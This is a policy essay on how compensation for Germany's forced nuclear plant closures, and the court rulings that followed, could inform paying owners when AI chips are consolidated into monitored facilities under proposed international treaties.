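# Compensation for Closed Power Plants as a Model for Consolidating AI Chips

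## What chip consolidation would take from owners, and what closing a power plant takes

Chip consolidation means moving AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models, into a limited number of declared, monitored facilities, with or without a change of owner. Several proposals for international agreements to limit AI development include it. Training an advanced model takes thousands of these chips, so governments that distrust one another could check each other's compliance more easily if they knew where the chips were. But most of the chips belong to companies that bought them lawfully, which raises the question of what a state would owe those companies if it ordered the chips into monitored facilities.

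No state has yet had to decide whether and how to compensate owners for consolidating their AI chips, but several have faced the same question with power plants. Since the early 2000s, governments in Europe and North America have forced working nuclear and coal plants to close, and the owners have asked for compensation. Some governments paid because a court required it, some negotiated a sum or held auctions, and some gave owners years of notice but no money. A government could use the prices, timetables and legal arguments from these cases for chips to the extent that a chip owner's loss resembles a plant owner's, which depends on what consolidation would take away.

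### What the proposals ask of chip owners

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

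To enforce those limits, Article V requires monitoring of every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold follows from the training limits. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner below the threshold could break the ban only very slowly. Few private individuals own that much hardware. MIRI's *Summary*, an abridged version from May 2026, compares that amount to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

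What happens to a cluster then depends on its size. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their operators install tamper-evident equipment and physical security. If a site cannot meet the standard, its chips must move. Clusters below 1,000 move into larger facilities, biggest sites first. The appendix gives no default for clusters between the two sizes. In every case, owners may keep title and continue permitted activities, such as running existing models, by remote access if necessary. Scher and colleagues do not find this "overly onerous", since cloud customers already work that way. The comparison fits a firm that rents its computing better than a laboratory that would have to empty a server room it built with its own power supply and cooling.

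Owners would also have fewer rights over the chips they still owned. They could transfer chips only with 14 days' notice and the consent of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. Broken chips would count as working ones until that body certified their destruction, and owners could not sell the parts without its permission. The body could ask a country to consolidate further at any time, so a site that stayed open in the first round might have to be emptied later. If inspectors could not verify what the chips in a facility were doing, the facility would have to shut down.

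A short passage in an appendix discusses payment under the heading of storage and compensation programs. Governments "may offer compensation" to people and organizations that come forward with their chips. They could buy the chips outright, or let owners keep control of them in a monitored facility. They could also offer subsidized electricity as an inducement, and buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs and uses them secretly. The passage contains no price formula, no date for valuing the chips, and no rule for whether an owner should recover the purchase cost, the resale price or the lost earnings.

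A table in the same appendix rates these programs as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents inside a country and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but gives them no rating for clusters of 10,000 or more. Compensation here is mainly a way to get owners of small clusters to come forward. The owners of the largest data centers, who would lose the right to train new frontier models, are easy to find without it, and the passage offers them nothing specific. A government that adopted the treaty would have to work out their claims itself.

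A second proposal, Plan A, would relocate more chips but impose fewer prohibitions. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published by a group of AI forecasters in July 2026, recommends the plan rather than predicting it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor speaking only for himself, the United States and China would move almost all chips to licensed data centers that each side's auditors could visit. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. AI companies would keep training models at the licensed sites, under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together.

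No government appears to have adopted or formally proposed chip consolidation by early October 2026. The nearest official measure was a draft US rule on chip exports. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reported that even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster. The draft covered future sales abroad, not chips already installed in American data centers. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

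Since then, politics has mostly moved in the opposite direction. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. The safety pact that followed at the end of the month is voluntary, and *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the president supports building more data centers. Policy researchers are still interested in verification. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

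### Four degrees of intrusion

These proposals bundle together several quite different burdens on an owner. It helps to separate four of them.

**Monitoring in place** leaves the chips, the building and the business where they are. The owner pays for security equipment, puts up with inspectors and runs some risk that trade secrets leak. Plan A would start at this level, requiring chip buyers to register, accept inspections and get a permit for resale. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that the plan's rules as a whole would add a few percent to the price of chips. The plan would eventually install software that let either government halt the chips at any moment. The owner would lose nothing on the first day but would hold an asset that a foreign state could switch off.

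**Relocation** moves the chips into someone else's building. The owner keeps title and remote access but gives up physical control. Relocation also involves moving costs, downtime, perhaps a hosting fee, and the loss of the old site's value as a data center. Scher and colleagues note that the receiving facilities may need new capacity first, which someone would have to finance.

**A ban on some uses** can apply to chips that never move. Under the MIRI treaty, a company with 100,000 H100s would keep them all but could not use any to train a new frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a milder scheme, a "Secure Chips Agreement" with a registry of advanced chips and a prohibition on excessively risky training runs. Governments could also build such a ban into the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International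 Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a model's answers to users but are far too slow for training a model jointly with other groups.

**Purchase or destruction** ends the owner's interest in the chips. In the MIRI draft, this covers chips that governments buy and broken chips that they scrap. It could cover far more if a country left the treaty, because that country would have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The treaty draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has nearly the same text, but one difference matters to owners. It lists among the benefits of centralization that states could more easily "destroy" a persistent violator's chips, where the MIRI draft has "disable".

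The burdens are listed from the lightest interference with the property to the heaviest, which may not match the size of the owner's loss. A ban on frontier training could cost a leading AI developer far more than relocation would cost a university, even though the developer's machines would stay where they are. More than one burden can apply to the same cluster, since a relocated cluster would also be subject to the training ban.

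Closing a power plant is easier to classify. It is formally a ban on use, since the state withdraws the right to generate electricity, but the plant is good for nothing else, so the economic effect is close to destroying it. The owner usually keeps the land, the buildings and the grid connection, along with the clean-up bill.

### Taking property and restricting its use

That difference between form and effect matters because many legal systems treat taking property differently from restricting its use. The state normally has to pay when it takes property for itself or gives it to someone else, but when it only limits how property is used, the owner normally bears the cost, as landlords do with fire codes and factory owners do with pollution limits. Disputes arise over restrictions so severe that they leave the owner with little.

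The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest in one sentence that American chip centralization might rely on this clause. The clause fits outright purchase better than the rest of their plan, since they also stress that governments need not own the chips. The Supreme Court held in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922) that a regulation that goes too far counts as a taking, and American courts have disagreed ever since about how far that is. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court treated an order requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop as a taking, which gave movable goods the same protection as land against physical seizure. An order to ship chips to another company's building, while leaving the owner with title and remote access, falls somewhere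 between a seizure and a regulation. Lawyers for the owner and the government would dispute whether the loss of possession matters more than the rights the owner keeps.

German constitutional law similarly distinguishes expropriation from limits on use. In an expropriation, the state acquires the property for itself or another beneficiary. For a limit on use, it owes compensation only if the burden would otherwise be disproportionate. The country's Constitutional Court had to decide which category the nuclear phase-out belonged to.

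The classification decides whether an owner can demand money or has to bargain for it. It does not settle the amount.

### Three measures of the loss

When owners and governments disagree about the amount of compensation, they often disagree about which quantity to measure. Net book value is what an asset cost, minus the depreciation already recorded in the owner's accounts. Market value is what a willing buyer would pay for the asset on a given date. Forgone profit is the net earnings the owner would have made if the asset had kept running.

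The figures below are invented for illustration, apart from two inputs for the chips. Suppose a coal plant cost $1 billion, its owner depreciates it evenly over 40 years, and the state closes it after 25. With 15 years of depreciation left, its book value is $375 million. The plant would have earned $60 million a year after running costs over those 15 years, which is $900 million in total, or about $514 million today at a discount rate of 8 percent a year. A buyer who already expected stricter climate rules might have offered only $250 million for the plant.

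A cluster of 320 H100s, small enough that the MIRI treaty would relocate it, cost $10 million at the 2025 price. Depreciated evenly over five years, it has a book value of $6 million after two. The price of computing power falls 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that rate, the same capacity would cost $4.9 million new after two years, and a buyer probably wouldn't pay more than that for used chips. If the cluster would have earned profits of $4 million, $3 million and $2 million in its last three years, the owner loses $9 million in profit, or $7.9 million after discounting.

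| Illustrative figures, in millions of dollars | Coal plant | Cluster of 320 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 1,000 | 10 |
| Net book value | 375 | 6 |
| Market value | 250 | 4.9 |
| Forgone profit, total | 900 | 9 |
| Forgone profit, discounted at 8 percent | 514 | 7.9 |

For the plant, the highest figure is 3.6 times the lowest, and for the cluster it is 1.8 times. Other assumptions would widen these gaps. A plant that has run for 40 years has a book value of zero in this example, even if it still earns $60 million a year, so its owner would get nothing under that measure and a large sum under another. Paying book value for a new plant that loses money, by contrast, would rescue its owner from a bad investment. A company that trains its own AI models might claim the profits of a model it had not yet built. Those profits could be many times the price of the chips, and no one could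 verify them.

Compensation at market value would depend on the date used to set the price. Announcing a training ban would probably lower the price of chips suited to training, so an owner paid the next day's price would bear a loss that the state had caused. But the MIRI treaty would also halt chip production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor, and the resulting scarcity might raise the price of chips that owners may still use for permitted work.

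All three measures suit the complete loss of an asset, which is roughly what happens when a plant closes, but chip consolidation would often cause only a partial loss. If relocation put the cluster in the example out of service for three weeks, the owner would lose about $230,000 in earnings, plus the cost of transport and hosting. A government could not work out what to pay for that from the chips' book value or resale price. If a ban on some uses cut the cluster's earnings by 40 percent, the discounted loss would be about $3.1 million, but the owner would still hold chips that someone might buy. Compensation for the ban would depend on the difference between the cluster's value with the rule and its value without it, and the value without the rule would have to be estimated for a market that the rule had abolished.

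## Tradable production quotas in Germany's 2002 nuclear phase-out

Germany's 2002 law on closing its nuclear plants gave each plant a residual electricity volume, the amount of electricity it could still generate before losing its right to operate. The owners received no cash, but they could recover their investment by selling this electricity. They could also move volumes between plants, which gave them, rather than the state, most of the control over when each plant closed.

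### How the volumes stood in for a payment

Government officials and managers from four utilities initialled the agreement behind the law on 14 June 2000. In the federal government's published text (Bundesregierung, 2000), both sides keep their own views of nuclear power, but the companies respect the decision to end it. Both sides expected the deal not to lead to compensation claims between them.

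The negotiators assumed that each plant would run for 32 years from the start of commercial operation and counted the years remaining on 1 January 2000. They multiplied that number by a reference output, which was the plant's average annual output in its five best years between 1990 and 1999, plus 5.5 percent for technical improvements and reduced obligations to hold capacity in reserve.

Neckarwestheim 2, the youngest plant, began commercial operation on 15 April 1989, according to Lexmea's *Atomgesetz*, an online copy of the Atomic Energy Act. Its 32 years of operation would have ended in April 2021, 21.3 years after the count began. Its quota was 236.04 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a million megawatt-hours), which averages 11.1 TWh a year over that period, or 10.5 TWh before the supplement. In an annex, the German government lists 19 plants with a combined quota of 2,516.05 TWh, enough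 for almost 15 years at their combined reference output.

The formula was generous because few plants match the average of their five best years every year, let alone exceed it by 5.5 percent. A plant with ordinary output would therefore run for longer than its 32 years. The volume also protected owners against breakdowns, since a reactor shut down for a year of repairs kept its allowance. Under a fixed closing date, the owner would have lost a year of sales.

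The government also promised not to interfere with plants that met the legal requirements, not to raise the safety standard on its own initiative and not to single out nuclear power for new taxes. The companies agreed to safety reviews every ten years and took note of a planned ban on new plants. The deal worsened an existing quarrel within the Green party, which was in government and had campaigned against nuclear power for years. Blätter (2000), a political monthly that reprinted the agreement, reports that 64.4 percent of a party conference nevertheless backed the government's course. Parliament wrote the deal into law in April 2002.

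One allocation settled a legal claim with production quota instead of money. RWE, one of the four utilities, was suing the state of Rhineland-Palatinate for damages over its reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, which was already out of service. In return for dropping the lawsuit and its application for an operating licence, RWE received 107.25 TWh to use at other plants, nearly ten years of output from a reactor like Neckarwestheim 2. This brought the national total to 2,623.30 TWh.

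### Moving volumes from old plants to new ones

Owners could transfer production quotas from an older plant to a newer one, or from a smaller plant to a larger one, by notifying the radiation protection office. The negotiators expected them to shift production to more economical plants. Transfers from a newer plant to an older one needed the government's agreement, unless the newer plant closed at the same time. Mülheim-Kärlich's quota could go only to listed plants, most of them newer, and no more than 20 percent of it could go to the older Biblis B.

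The utility EnBW, for example, came to own both Philippsburg 1 and Neckarwestheim 2. Philippsburg 1 began commercial operation in March 1980 and received a quota of 87.14 TWh, or about 7.1 TWh a year until March 2012. If the owner closed it three years early and transferred the unused 21.4 TWh to Neckarwestheim 2, that plant would need about 23 months to generate it.

| Hypothetical transfer | Philippsburg 1 | Neckarwestheim 2 | Both plants |
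|---|---|---|---|
| Output without a transfer | 87.1 TWh | 236.0 TWh | 323.2 TWh |
| Closing date without a transfer | March 2012 | April 2021 | |
| Output with a transfer | 65.8 TWh | 257.4 TWh | 323.2 TWh |
| Closing date with a transfer | March 2009 | March 2023 | |

The total stays at 323.2 TWh, but the last reactor closes almost two years later. The owner saves three years of staff and maintenance costs at the old plant and pays 23 months of those costs at the new one. It also waits more than a decade for income it could have had by 2012, so the transfer is profitable only if the savings or higher electricity prices make up for the delay.

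This flexibility made the safety regulator's job harder. A reactor that will close in three years may not justify an expensive upgrade, but one that can receive more volume may run for much longer. The environment ministry therefore offered RWE a deal on Biblis A, an old plant with unresolved upgrade requirements. If RWE gave up transfers to the plant and committed to a fixed remaining output, the ministry would decide within three months on a package of upgrades proportionate to that output.

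### Waiting for a different government

Because the quota fixed total output but set no closing date, owners could also delay closure by running reactors slowly. Philippsburg 1 would take one year to generate its last 7.1 TWh at its normal rate, and two years at half that rate. Running slowly is expensive, since a reactor needs nearly the same staff whatever it produces, but it can be worth the cost if the owner expects the next government to raise the allowance. It also undermines the quota's purpose, because taking two years to generate one year's electricity produces about the same amount of waste but exposes the public to the risk of an accident for twice as long.

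Before the federal election of September 2009, critics accused operators of using downtimes and reduced production to make the quotas of their oldest reactors last longer. The law did not forbid this. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, the 2002 rules left such business decisions to the owners.

According to the judgment, Biblis B still had 7.8 TWh left in August 2011 and Brunsbüttel had 11 TWh, although both had started up in 1976 and their 32 years would have ended around 2008 or 2009. These balances do not prove that anyone slowed a reactor on purpose, because long repairs and the generous formula would also have left volumes unused.

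Some owners instead tried to increase the volumes of their old plants. Moving volumes from newer plants to older ones needed the environment ministry's consent, and BMUV (2007), a legal opinion for the ministry, deals with requests to do so. RWE and Vattenfall, a utility owned by the Swedish state, had a rival opinion from their own lawyers, and the economics ministry had obtained another. The agreement clearly stated the principle that volumes should move from old plants to new ones, but it contained no test for when the government should allow an exception. Each request therefore reopened the political argument over how long the oldest reactors should run.

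The centre-right coalition that took office after the election gave the owners far more than any transfer could have. In December 2010 parliament added eight years to plants that had started up by 1980 and 14 years to younger ones, an average of about 12. The bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Elften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, did this by adding a second column of electricity volumes to the table in the act. The new volumes came to more than 1,804 TWh, over two-thirds of the original total and almost twice what the plants had left of their 2002 quotas.

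The extension lasted less than eight months. After the Fukushima reactor accident in March 2011, the same coalition passed a new law, which took effect on 6 August. It cancelled the additional volumes and, for the first time, gave each plant a final closing date. A plant now had to stop when it reached that date or used up its volume, whichever came first.

Shutdown deadlines mattered more than electricity quotas in the end. *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, from the federal nuclear waste office (BASE), describes how parliament moved the deadline for the last three reactors from December 2022 to 15 April 2023, regardless of how much of their quotas remained.

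### What the volumes sold for

Before 2011, companies could leave production volumes unused for years and the volumes stayed legally valid. RWE therefore had little reason to hurry, and in August 2011 it still had 99.15 of Mülheim-Kärlich's 107.25 TWh. The closing dates then made a volume worthless unless a reactor had time left to use it. Seven of the plants that had to stop immediately held another 130.9 TWh, including 88.2 TWh at Krümmel, near Hamburg.

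The law still allowed owners to sell these volumes, but there were few possible buyers. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, only E.ON and EnBW were likely to have reactors with enough time left to use extra volumes, and E.ON accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of what the two could take. Together they could not use everything on offer. The sellers faced a deadline and the buyers did not need to buy, so a low price was likely.

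The main dispute was over Krümmel, which E.ON and Vattenfall each half owned. PreussenElektra, E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, argued that half of the plant's volume already belonged to it, and sued for a free transfer of 44 TWh. Vattenfall insisted on a reasonable price, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act required owners to market their volumes on reasonable terms. While the case was pending in 2019, the two companies agreed that 10 TWh would go to E.ON's Grohnde reactor for a payment that Vattenfall would return if it lost. Neither claim was obviously unreasonable, since the 2000 agreement had assigned volumes to plants without a rule for dividing a jointly owned plant's volume between its shareholders.

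In September 2020 the Constitutional Court told parliament to ensure that PreussenElektra could use its Krümmel volume within its own group, according to E.ON's law firm, Gleiss Lutz. The government and the utilities reached a settlement in 2021. According to the environment ministry's summary of the terms, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, each company received a share of the volumes of the jointly owned Krümmel and Brunsbüttel plants, free of charge and in proportion to its ownership, and the companies reversed the earlier paid transfers.

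PreussenElektra then bought another 13 TWh of Krümmel's volume from Vattenfall for €181 million, or €13.92 per megawatt-hour. EnBW was to get an option on up to 2 TWh at the same price.

That figure is weak evidence of what a quota is worth in an open market. The federal government paid Vattenfall a further €19.30 per megawatt-hour, which brought its receipts up to the €33.22 that the state was paying for volumes no plant could use. Vattenfall therefore received the same amount per megawatt-hour whatever PreussenElektra paid. Irrek (2021), in a comment on the bill that implemented the settlement, notes that nobody had published the estimates behind the prices. The price also dates from the last two years of the phase-out, when few reactors were left to use the volumes. A buyer in 2002 would have had almost two decades and 19 plants in which to use what it bought.

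### A computation allowance for chips

A government could try a similar scheme with chips, though this idea is an extrapolation from the German law and does not come from the MIRI treaty or Plan A. Each cluster owner would receive an allowance of computation, measured in floating-point operations, which it could use on its own chips or sell to another licensed site. An owner with a small, aging cluster could shut it down and sell the remaining allowance to a monitored data center. The buyer would pay for the consolidation, and the state would not need to fund it or set the price.

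Metering computation would be much harder than metering electricity was. German operators measured each plant's output and reported it monthly, independent experts checked the meters, and auditors certified the data. A reactor sells one product through a grid connection, but a chip has no equivalent meter. The number of operations a chip performs per second depends on the numerical precision of the work, so inspectors would need records of precision as well as running time. They would also need to know whether the chips were training a model or running an existing one, and whether several sites were working on the same training run. Electricity use is easier to measure, but newer chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour, so a limit on electricity would allow more computation after each upgrade. Nobody can run a reactor in secret, but an owner with undeclared chips could sell its whole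 allowance and keep computing.

Even with perfect meters, a fixed total may be the wrong limit, because a buyer could use an allowance much faster than the seller would have. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so the cluster of 320 H100s from the earlier example would perform about 10^25 a year. Its allowance for three remaining years would be 3 × 10^25 operations. A data center with 100,000 H100s could buy that allowance and use it up in three and a half days. The total would be unchanged, but the buyer could put all of it into a single training run 30 times the size of the largest one the MIRI treaty would allow.

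Transfers from old plants to new ones suited the German government because they retired the oldest reactors first. The same rule for chips would move computation toward the largest and most modern data centers, which are the best places to train a frontier model. Saving an allowance for later could make matters worse, since better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. A lifetime total does not limit when the computation happens or how much of it goes into one run, and a government worried about how fast AI advances would care about both.

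If the government capped each site's monthly use, restricted the size of training runs separately, and let unused allowances lapse every year, owners would gain little by waiting for a friendlier government. But an allowance that lapses is worth less to its owner, and is harder to sell if only a few companies have the spare chips to use it. If the government added the expiry dates after issuing the allowances, it would repeat what Germany did in 2011, when new closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall with production quotas they could not use and a claim for compensation.

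## What Germany's Constitutional Court said must be paid for

E.ON, RWE, Vattenfall and the company that ran the Krümmel reactor challenged the 2011 law before the Federal Constitutional Court. On 6 December 2016, the court upheld most of it. Parliament was free to set closing dates and to cancel the extra volumes it had granted in 2010 without paying for them. But it owed some form of settlement to RWE and Vattenfall for the 2002 volumes they could no longer use, and to owners who had invested because of the 2010 extension.

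The companies did not challenge the original decision to end nuclear power, so the court measured their losses against the position of owners whose plants would close anyway once they had used up their quotas. The losses would have been much larger if the court had assumed the plants could run indefinitely.

### Why the closures were not an expropriation

Under Article 14 of the German constitution, the state must pay when it expropriates property. The utilities argued that parliament had expropriated part of their property by cutting the amount of electricity they could produce. The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed, because neither the closing dates nor the cancelled volumes had transferred any property right to the state or a third party, according to its press release on the judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The utilities still owned their plants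 in 2011, and nobody else gained the right to generate the cancelled electricity.

The court held that a restriction on use is not an expropriation, even if it makes the property worthless to its owner. Its earlier decisions had been inconsistent about whether the state had to acquire something for an expropriation to occur, and the judges gave two reasons for requiring it. First, constitutional protection had expanded over the decades from land and goods to shares, patents and social insurance claims, and parliament could not regulate all of these if every serious restriction triggered the strict rules on expropriation. Second, when a state takes away property it doesn't want, the reason is usually a problem with the property itself, and the judges' examples included the proceeds of crime and banned breeds of dog.

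The constitution protects an owner's use of a plant, and the volumes determined how much use was left, so they shared in the plant's protection. They were not separate property, because an owner could transfer them only to another German reactor and they were worthless without one. An operating licence was not property either, since it is the state's permission to do something dangerous.

The narrow definition of expropriation left a gap, because a state could ruin an owner without acquiring anything. The court therefore required parliament to examine laws that could do this with particular care and to ask whether they were acceptable only if the owner was paid. One factor is how far the owner is responsible for the danger the law addresses. Payment is supposed to be the exception, however, and parliament should first try exemptions or transition periods. An owner must also challenge an excessive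 restriction rather than accept it and demand money.

### What weighed for the state and for the owners

A limit on use must be proportionate, meaning it must serve a legitimate aim, help achieve that aim, go no further than necessary and impose a reasonable burden. The closures easily passed the first three parts. Ending the risk of an accident sooner was a legitimate aim, even though foreign reactors near the border would keep running.

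In weighing the burden on owners, the judges first gave parliament more freedom than it would have with most property. Nuclear plants belong to corporations and do little to protect anyone's personal freedom. They also supply the public with energy, and an accident could do extreme damage. Nobody had solved final waste disposal. The state had also made the industry possible by permitting nuclear power in 1959 and then subsidizing it.

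The companies replied that parliament had acted irrationally. It had extended the plants' lives in 2010 knowing the risks, then reversed itself months later although Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The court agreed about the evidence but did not find the reversal irrational. How much risk to accept from a very unlikely but enormous accident is partly a political judgment, so parliament could respond to a change in public acceptance. But the court warned that the wish to follow public opinion will often not be enough to justify a sudden reversal that destroys investments deserving protection.

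In the owners' favor, the court weighed the money they had spent on building and maintaining the plants, which past subsidies did not cancel out. The owners could also cite what the government had promised them in 2000 and the fact that the closing dates affected competitors unequally. These arguments counted more for some claims than for others.

### Which losses deserved protection

The strongest claim was for the 2002 volumes. They had compensated the owners for losing the right to run their plants indefinitely, and were meant to last long enough for them to recover their investment and earn an adequate profit. Parliament had also adopted them as a transitional rule that companies could rely on. The court held that parliament can end such a rule early only if keeping it would seriously harm important public interests, and that a changed political view of the risk is not enough.

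Two of the four utilities, E.ON and EnBW, could still use all the electricity volumes they had received. The court compared each company's remaining volumes with what its own reactors could generate before their closing dates, because it did not consider selling volumes to a competitor a reasonable alternative in a market with two buyers.

| Company | Position under the 2011 closing dates | Share of its 2002 volumes lost | Share of its volumes left at the end of 2010 lost |
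|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | About 46 TWh unusable | About 30% | About 66% |
| RWE | 36 to 42 TWh unusable | 5 to 6% | 19 to 22% |
| E.ON | More than 35 TWh of spare capacity | None | None |
| EnBW | At least 9 TWh of spare capacity | None | None |

The court found no good reason for this difference. Krümmel was among the plants Parliament closed at once. It had operated for only 27.4 years and was the only reactor to fall well short of the 32 years the negotiators had assumed. The government named no specific safety defect there. The judges did not hold Krümmel's long outages against Vattenfall, because the 2002 law had set no deadline for using the volumes. RWE's shortfall came mainly from the Mülheim-Kärlich volume, which RWE had received for giving up a lawsuit.

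Protecting these volumes would also have placed little burden on the public. The combined shortfall equalled about eight and a half years of output from one reactor, compared with a total of roughly 262 reactor-years in the 2002 law. Parliament could even have avoided the shortfall by spacing the closing dates differently, without changing the last one.

The 2010 volumes were more than 20 times as large as this shortfall, and parliament could cancel them without compensation. The companies had done nothing to earn these volumes, which did not make up for any earlier restriction. A new government had granted them as a matter of energy policy. They had also existed too briefly for the companies to have adapted their business to them. Cancelling them shortened the plants' lives by an average of 12 years, which considerably reduced risk.

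But the court held that the law should have contained some settlement for money that owners had actually spent because of the extension. The companies were entitled to take the extension as encouragement to invest, and did not have to expect parliament to reverse it before the next election. E.ON and RWE gave examples of such spending, and argued that Biblis A would have closed by mid-2011 without further upgrades if parliament had not passed the extension. The court did not check these cases.

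The court protected investments made in reliance on the extension only if they fell within a period of less than five months. The period began on 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) voted for the extension, and ended on 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium, a safety review during which some reactors shut down. The governing parties had promised an extension a year before the vote and introduced the bill a month before it, but anyone who invested before the vote did so at their own risk. Public doubts about whether the extension was constitutional did not weaken the owners' position, because only the court could settle them. Owners could not claim separately for investments connected with the 2002 volumes, since a settlement for the volumes would already cover those investments.

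### What parliament had to do, and by when

The court left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament could let some reactors run longer, guarantee the companies a way to sell their volumes on economically reasonable terms, or pay them. If it chose to pay, the amount had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of the lost electricity. The court gave no formula for calculating it.

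The ruling was a modest victory for the companies. The judges ordered the government to refund a third of the legal costs of RWE, Vattenfall and Krümmel, and a quarter of E.ON's.

### How a company owned by Sweden could sue

Vattenfall's right to bring the case was in dispute because the Swedish state owned all of the company through a chain of subsidiaries. State bodies in Germany and companies that the German state controls generally cannot claim constitutional rights, because the state cannot both hold those rights and be the party that must respect them.

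The court admitted Vattenfall's complaint "as an exception", even though the company belonged to the Swedish state. The usual objection to complaints from state-owned companies did not quite fit, since Sweden has no duty to guarantee the constitutional rights of people in Germany. But those rights are meant to protect private people, and Vattenfall had no private owners. European law was the deciding factor. EU companies that operate for profit have the right to set up business in other member states, whether they are private or state-owned. Without a constitutional complaint, Vattenfall would have had no legal protection against the 2011 law, while its private competitors could sue and a company owned by the German state could defend its interests inside the government.

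### The failed compensation law of 2018

Parliament left the correction until late. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 12. Sitzung* (2018) records that the responsible committee heard experts on 13 June 2018, 17 days before the deadline. One of them, the law professor Markus Ludwigs, later wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* (2020) that the bill drew massive criticism at the hearing.

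The bill made state payment a last resort. Companies first had to try to sell their unused volumes to competitors, according to parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2020). They could apply for public money only in 2023, and the environment ministry would set the amount. According to Alpmann Schmidt (2021), a publisher of law-course materials, a company also had to prove it had made serious efforts to transfer the volumes on appropriate terms between 4 July 2018 and the end of 2022.

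Vattenfall and its two plant companies went back to court and won. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), the judges found that the new law had never entered into force. Parliament had been concerned about the rules on state aid, which is public money that favours particular firms and normally needs the European Commission's approval. It therefore made the law take effect only once the Commission approved it or stated "in a binding manner" that no approval was necessary. Germany never filed the formal notification that could have produced a binding answer. The Commission's competition department sent an informal letter instead, and the environment ministry announced in the official gazette that the condition had been met. In a case that Vattenfall brought, the EU's General Court had already found in July 2019 that the letter was not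 binding.

This mistake was easy to avoid. When an earlier law on nuclear waste used the same wording, the government notified the Commission as a precaution. Parliament could also have deleted the condition, even after passing the law. The mistake made the whole amendment ineffective, including the payments for wasted investments, which Vattenfall had not challenged.

Bringing the law into force unchanged would not have been enough either. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), its press release on the order, the court said that a state may refuse to pay an owner who turns down a reasonable private sale. But under this rule the companies had to decide on offers without knowing which terms they would have to accept, so they could either take a bad price or hold out and risk getting nothing. The rules for jointly owned plants were also too vague. They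 limited claims to half or two-thirds of a plant's volumes, and Vattenfall feared that the ministry would reduce its share again.

The court told parliament to pass a new law as soon as possible. By then, more than nine years after the closures, no compensation rule had taken effect.

### The same test applied to chips

The judgment concerns reactors and binds only German authorities, so applying it to chips requires inference. Its implications are fairly clear for some of the burdens that chip consolidation would impose. Monitoring chips where they are limits their use, but is probably proportionate even without payment, since owners could continue their work. A ban on frontier training also limits use, however much it costs owners. If the ban wiped out most of the value of a developer's 100,000 H100s, the developer could not claim expropriation and would have to argue that the burden was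 unreasonable.

Relocation is harder to classify. If the owner keeps title and remains the only user of the chips, nobody else acquires anything, so the order looks like a limit on use. But the owner does lose physical possession, which German law protects as part of property, so a court would have to look closely at the burden on the owner. If the law also let the government or the host use some of the capacity, part of the owner's right would pass to them, and the argument that the order is an expropriation would be much stronger.

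A compulsory purchase would be an expropriation, at least if the state kept the chips or passed them on. Seizing chips to destroy them might not be. Oddly, a government would then have to pay for a cluster it seized for public research, but would owe money for one it destroyed only if the burden on the owner was otherwise disproportionate. That would depend partly on the owner's responsibility for the danger, so a university that used its chips for climate modelling would have a better claim to payment than a company that had been training the AI models the law was meant to stop.

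Chip owners might get more protection than the utilities did. Nuclear plants operated under a special law from the start, whereas companies bought most of their chips on an ordinary market and use them for many harmless purposes. Parliament's unusual freedom also depended on the danger of nuclear power. A government could make a similar argument about frontier training, where the possible damage is extreme and its probability is disputed, but the argument would be much less convincing for a cluster that runs a bank's software.

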